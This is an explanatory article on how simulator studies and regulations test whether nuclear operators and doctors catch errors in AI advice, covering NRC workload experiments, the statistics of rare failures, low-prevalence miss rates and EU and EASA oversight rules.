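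The instructors gave the physical panels 77 and the touchscreens 41 on a usability scale from 0 to 100, where an average system scores about 68. With six people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 61 points. Practice cannot explain the touchscreens' lower score, because the instructors had already seen the emergencies when they used them, though they were slightly less familiar with that simulator. They also reported more effort and frustration with the touchscreens.

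On a simulated reactor's touchscreen, one button kept acting after the operator had lifted their finger, and nobody noticed until the reactor shut down. Glare was also a problem, and turning off the lights helped the operators somewhat but hid the controls from the examiner. Researchers who tested AI advice on such a simulator might mistake slips caused by the screens for effects of the advice.

### Can students stand in for reactor operators?

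The NRC has also studied how much a simplified simulator loses. It has to review new control rooms, but it had little evidence from nuclear plants, and trained operators are scarce. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* list seven volumes of this research, published between January 2023 and February 2026. The experiments that compared students with former operators tested whether novices on simple equipment show the same workload as experts, but they did not include AI advice.

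For *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (2023), Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues recruited 156 university students to play a reactor operator during a loss of all alternating-current power. The researchers cut one panel from 197 controls to 113 and shortened the codes on the controls. Students learned to repeat instructions back, find controls and follow the procedure, and had two attempts to score 80% on each part of the training. Four failed, leaving 152. A researcher played the senior operator and gave the orders, while a trained student who was secretly working for the researchers played the second operator.

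The work consisted of three kinds of task:

- Checking meant finding a control and confirming its state once.
- Response implementation meant finding a control and opening or closing it.
- Detection meant watching a gauge for five minutes and acknowledging each of 60 small changes.

Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resource Questionnaire, which covers the mental processes a task used. They also gave spoken ratings from 1 to 5 while they worked. Sensors recorded heartbeat, brain waves, and blood flow and oxygen in the brain.

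*Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports on 48 former operators from power stations and the navy who followed a similar procedure, 18 on a touchscreen simulator and 30 on a full-scope simulator with physical panels from a decommissioned plant. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compares both groups with 71 students who had used touchscreens.

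| | Students, touchscreens | Former operators, touchscreens | Former operators, physical panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 71 | 18 | 30 |
| Average age | 20 | 46 | 55 |
| People with high overall workload (above 60 on the NASA-TLX) | 6 | 1 | 12 |

(The paper's workload categories for the students add up to 74 people instead of 71, so the 6 may be slightly off.)

On the touchscreens, students and former operators did not differ significantly in overall workload, in any of the six NASA-TLX scales, in brain waves or in heart rate variability. Both groups found detection the most demanding task. However, former operators reported less demand on a few mental processes, such as judging positions and quantities.

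This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is typical of these experiments, a comparison between groups of 71 and 18 people has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 15 points or more. The researchers had also simplified the students' panels so that novices would have a workload similar to the experts'. The result shows that this worked reasonably well, but it doesn't show that students could cope with the full panels.

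The type of simulator made a clearer difference. Former operators at the physical panels rated their workload higher while they worked than touchscreen users did, and their brain waves changed more. But they reported less frustration, averaging 18 compared with 35. Lin and colleagues' test of overall workload treats the 18 touchscreen users as an exact benchmark, which exaggerates the evidence, but a standard comparison of the two groups still gives a p-value of about 0.03.

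The equipment may not be the only cause, because the simulators also represented different plants, and the procedure had 69 steps at the physical panels but 48 on the touchscreens. One of the two operators at the physical panels had only one detection step. Hughes and colleagues conclude that results from digital simulators can be "conditionally generalized" to physical panels. The condition seems to be that researchers compare tasks within one simulator. Detection was the hardest task for most operators on both simulators, but the amount of workload on one did not predict the amount on the other.

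The workload measures also conflicted. Oxygen in the front of the brain rose most during detection, as expected for the hardest task, but brain waves linked to mental effort rose least. The researchers suggest that participants' attention faded as they watched the gauges, and that participants spent a smaller share of their time searching for controls. This is plausible, but the researchers would presumably have taken a large rise in these brain waves as a sign of high workload too. Detection also lasted about 25 minutes, compared with four to five for the other tasks, so part of its difficulty may have been tedium.

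### What experts do differently

Performance may differ even when workload matches. On the full-scope simulator, the researchers could not easily record whether operators did the tasks correctly, so they scored how well crews communicated instead. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people make the same errors on both kinds of equipment.

Experts do not always score better in a simulator. The students who had secretly played the second operator had practised for 30 sessions, and they outperformed the former operators on the touchscreens. All but one of the former operators were unfamiliar with the simulated plant. Those who had worked with other types of reactor had the most trouble, and sometimes misread which colour or switch direction meant "open".

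The former operators also acknowledged fewer than half of the gauge changes during detection. They may have been careless, or may have ignored small movements that would not matter in a plant. Some waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its limit before reporting it, to make sure the reading was stable. A researcher who scored only reaction time would have counted this sensible habit as a slow response.

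The main limitation for research on AI advice is that Hughes and colleagues recommend using students only for tasks that people can do by following rules or using practised skills. Judging whether an AI has misdiagnosed a fault usually takes knowledge of the plant, which students do not have. The NRC's results therefore give little support to studies that use novices to estimate how often professionals would catch an AI's errors.

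### What changes outside the simulator?

People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, because it nearly always does. This probably makes them more alert to bad advice than they would be on an ordinary workday. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, for example, students caught more wrong diagnoses if they had already seen the aid fail.

Researchers can reduce this effect by including many uneventful sessions and basing the main result on each person's first unexpected error, but this takes much more time. Twenty 45-minute sessions that each contain an error take 15 hours of simulator time. If only one session in ten contains an error, getting the same 20 takes 150 hours, which is 450 hours of operators' time with crews of three.

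Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, but it is unclear how this changes behaviour. Participants may take more risks because no patient will die, or override the AI more freely because they face no legal consequences. Small payments create stakes, but of a different kind. Licensing exams for nuclear plant operators come closer to the stakes of real work, because a candidate who fails a task critical to plant safety may be refused a licence. But candidates also know they are being watched and have a strong reason to follow the written procedure. Researchers can compare experiments with exams, routine training and reports of real incidents. If people respond to wrong advice similarly in all of these, the lack of real danger probably matters little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already keeps a database of how licensed operators perform in training scenarios.

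Time is harder to simulate. A session lasts hours, while staff may use an AI for months before it makes a serious mistake. During that time they may learn its weaknesses, or they may stop checking it and lose the skill to do so. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people who have only ever monitored a system could still take over. To find out, researchers could test the same staff before a system arrives, then again after one month and after six, with new cases of equal difficulty. Hospitals or plants that adopt the system later could serve as a comparison group. Field trials like the Learjet flights add real surroundings, but a few flights per pilot can't show the effects of months of use.

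Scripted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The intensive care study used extreme doses, but a real model's mistake may be an ordinary-looking dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Researchers can collect errors that a working system has made on past cases, have experts grade how hard each is to spot, and report detection rates for each grade. They can also run the system but hide its output from some participants, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, to see which errors people would have made anyway. Even then, the results apply to one version of the model, because an update may remove the familiar errors and introduce others that nobody has practised catching.

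### None out of 30 does not mean never

Suppose 30 doctors each face one piece of dangerous advice and none of them accepts it. If the true acceptance rate is p, then

chance that none of the 30 accepts it = (1 − p)³⁰

This chance is 5% when p is 9.5%, so even if almost one doctor in ten would accept the advice, one study in 20 would find nobody who did. Under the "rule of three", a quick approximation, the true failure rate could still be about 3 ÷ n after n independent trials without a failure.

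| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, not best estimates. The true rate may well be much lower, but the study cannot show that it is. (For very small samples the rule of three is too pessimistic, so the table gives exact figures.)

Giving each of the 30 doctors ten pieces of advice does not produce 300 independent trials, because a doctor who trusts the AI once will probably do so again. Suppose that 5% of doctors accept whatever the AI recommends and the rest always catch its errors. A group of 30 would have a 21% chance of including no trusting doctors, however many cases each doctor sees, so researchers need more participants to learn how behaviour varies between people.

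Such samples fall far short of what nuclear safety requires. Bye contrasts an AI that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. If operators were the only protection against the AI's errors, they could miss no more than one error in 60,000. No simulator study could demonstrate a miss rate that low. Plants have independent safety systems for this reason, and Bye suggests that AI may be acceptable in some roles if the safety case rests on those systems instead of on the AI.

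### Rare errors are easier to miss

Experimenters make AI errors common so that they have enough to analyse. A third of the advice in the intensive care study was unsafe. If a hospital's AI were dangerously wrong one time in a thousand, a doctor who saw ten recommendations a day, 250 days a year, would meet such an error two or three times a year. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust* that much of the research on trust uses automation of moderate or low reliability, which nuclear plants would be unlikely to install.

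People miss targets more often when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants search simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%. A laboratory test with many cancers would therefore have made the radiologists look much better than they were at work.

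Part of the reason is that people adjust to what they usually see. If only one recommendation in a thousand were unsafe, physicians who responded as they did in the intensive care study would stop about 350 safe ones for each unsafe one, and few doctors would keep that up. Suppose they became readier to accept the advice but no worse at judging it, so that their sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 1.5. This is what would happen over 10,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, with the study's own rates in the first row:

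| Safe advice they stop | Safe recommendations stopped | Unsafe advice they catch | Unsafe recommendations missed, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2,897 | 83% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 500 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 21% | 7.9 |

The calculation illustrates how large the effect could be, but it does not predict what doctors would do. Spotting a tumour differs from judging a recommendation, and an absurd dose may stand out however rare it is. Doctors could also become more tolerant of safe doses they disagree with and still catch as many dangerous ones. But we cannot assume that a detection rate of 83% in a study where a third of the advice is unsafe would hold in a hospital where almost all of it is safe.

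Waiting for natural errors would take too long, since a system that is wrong one time in a thousand has to make 100,000 recommendations to produce 100 errors. The mammogram study suggests planting a few test cases in normal work instead. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into scans of real luggage. Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea" of having a language model deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. In a control room or a hospital, something would have to block the planted advice before anyone acted on it. Frequent false advice would also take up time and could teach staff to ignore good advice.

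### How do simulator tests enter approval decisions?

American regulators use nuclear simulators to examine operators and evaluate control rooms. Operators normally take their exams on a simulator that copies their own plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects such a simulator to confirm it is acceptable for exams, according to its *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. The NRC does not count touchscreen copies as matching the plant, even if everything else is closely reproduced, but it can approve other simulators case by case.

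A new nuclear control room undergoes what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls integrated system validation. Trained crews handle normal operations and emergencies in a simulator of the complete design, and the developer judges the results against criteria chosen beforehand. Under the NRC's guidance, the simulator should have high physical and functional fidelity. According to Dickerson and colleagues, this includes the lighting, noise, temperature and humidity, and the delay before information reaches the operator.

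Bye argues that AI should not change these demands, and that the people and the technology have to pass together. Crews would then be tested with the AI adviser as part of the system. To learn whether crews catch the adviser's errors, the developer has to include wrong advice among the faults they must handle, just as it would include a failed pump. The developer also has to test enough crews, because if only two are tested and both pass, the true failure rate per crew could still be as high as 78%.

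In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 with guidance for machine-learning applications. The paper distinguishes systems that assist a person from those that work with a person as a team, and leaves more advanced automation for later guidance. Developers have to consider whether users can understand the system's explanations, communicate with it and deal with errors. A simulator study can supply evidence on all of these points, but the paper does not set a minimum share of the AI's errors that a pilot must catch. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance on trustworthy AI.

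The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of work. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
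- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

High-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply and many medical devices that use AI. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take its requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so Article 14 may apply later than the 2024 text states.

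Article 14 does not require a simulator test or specify how many errors people must catch. A developer could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether anyone would press the button in time. Bye asks when human oversight counts as fulfilled, and whether it is possible without "human insight". A simulator test can help answer these questions because it can show whether people notice an error, understand it and act before harm occurs.

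Such a test is better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out. If one trained crew follows dangerous advice, the developer knows this can happen and can look for the cause. If every crew rejects such advice, the test shows only that those crews, using that version of the AI, caught those errors when they knew they were being tested. An honest claim would give the number of people tested, the kinds of error, how often the errors occurred and the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

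No single test can show how well people will catch errors that nobody thought to include, or how well they will do after a year of good advice from the AI. To find out, the organisation using the AI has to record the AI's advice, what staff do with it and which errors come to light later. Even these records will miss some errors, because when a person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, there may be no override or complaint to prompt anyone to check.
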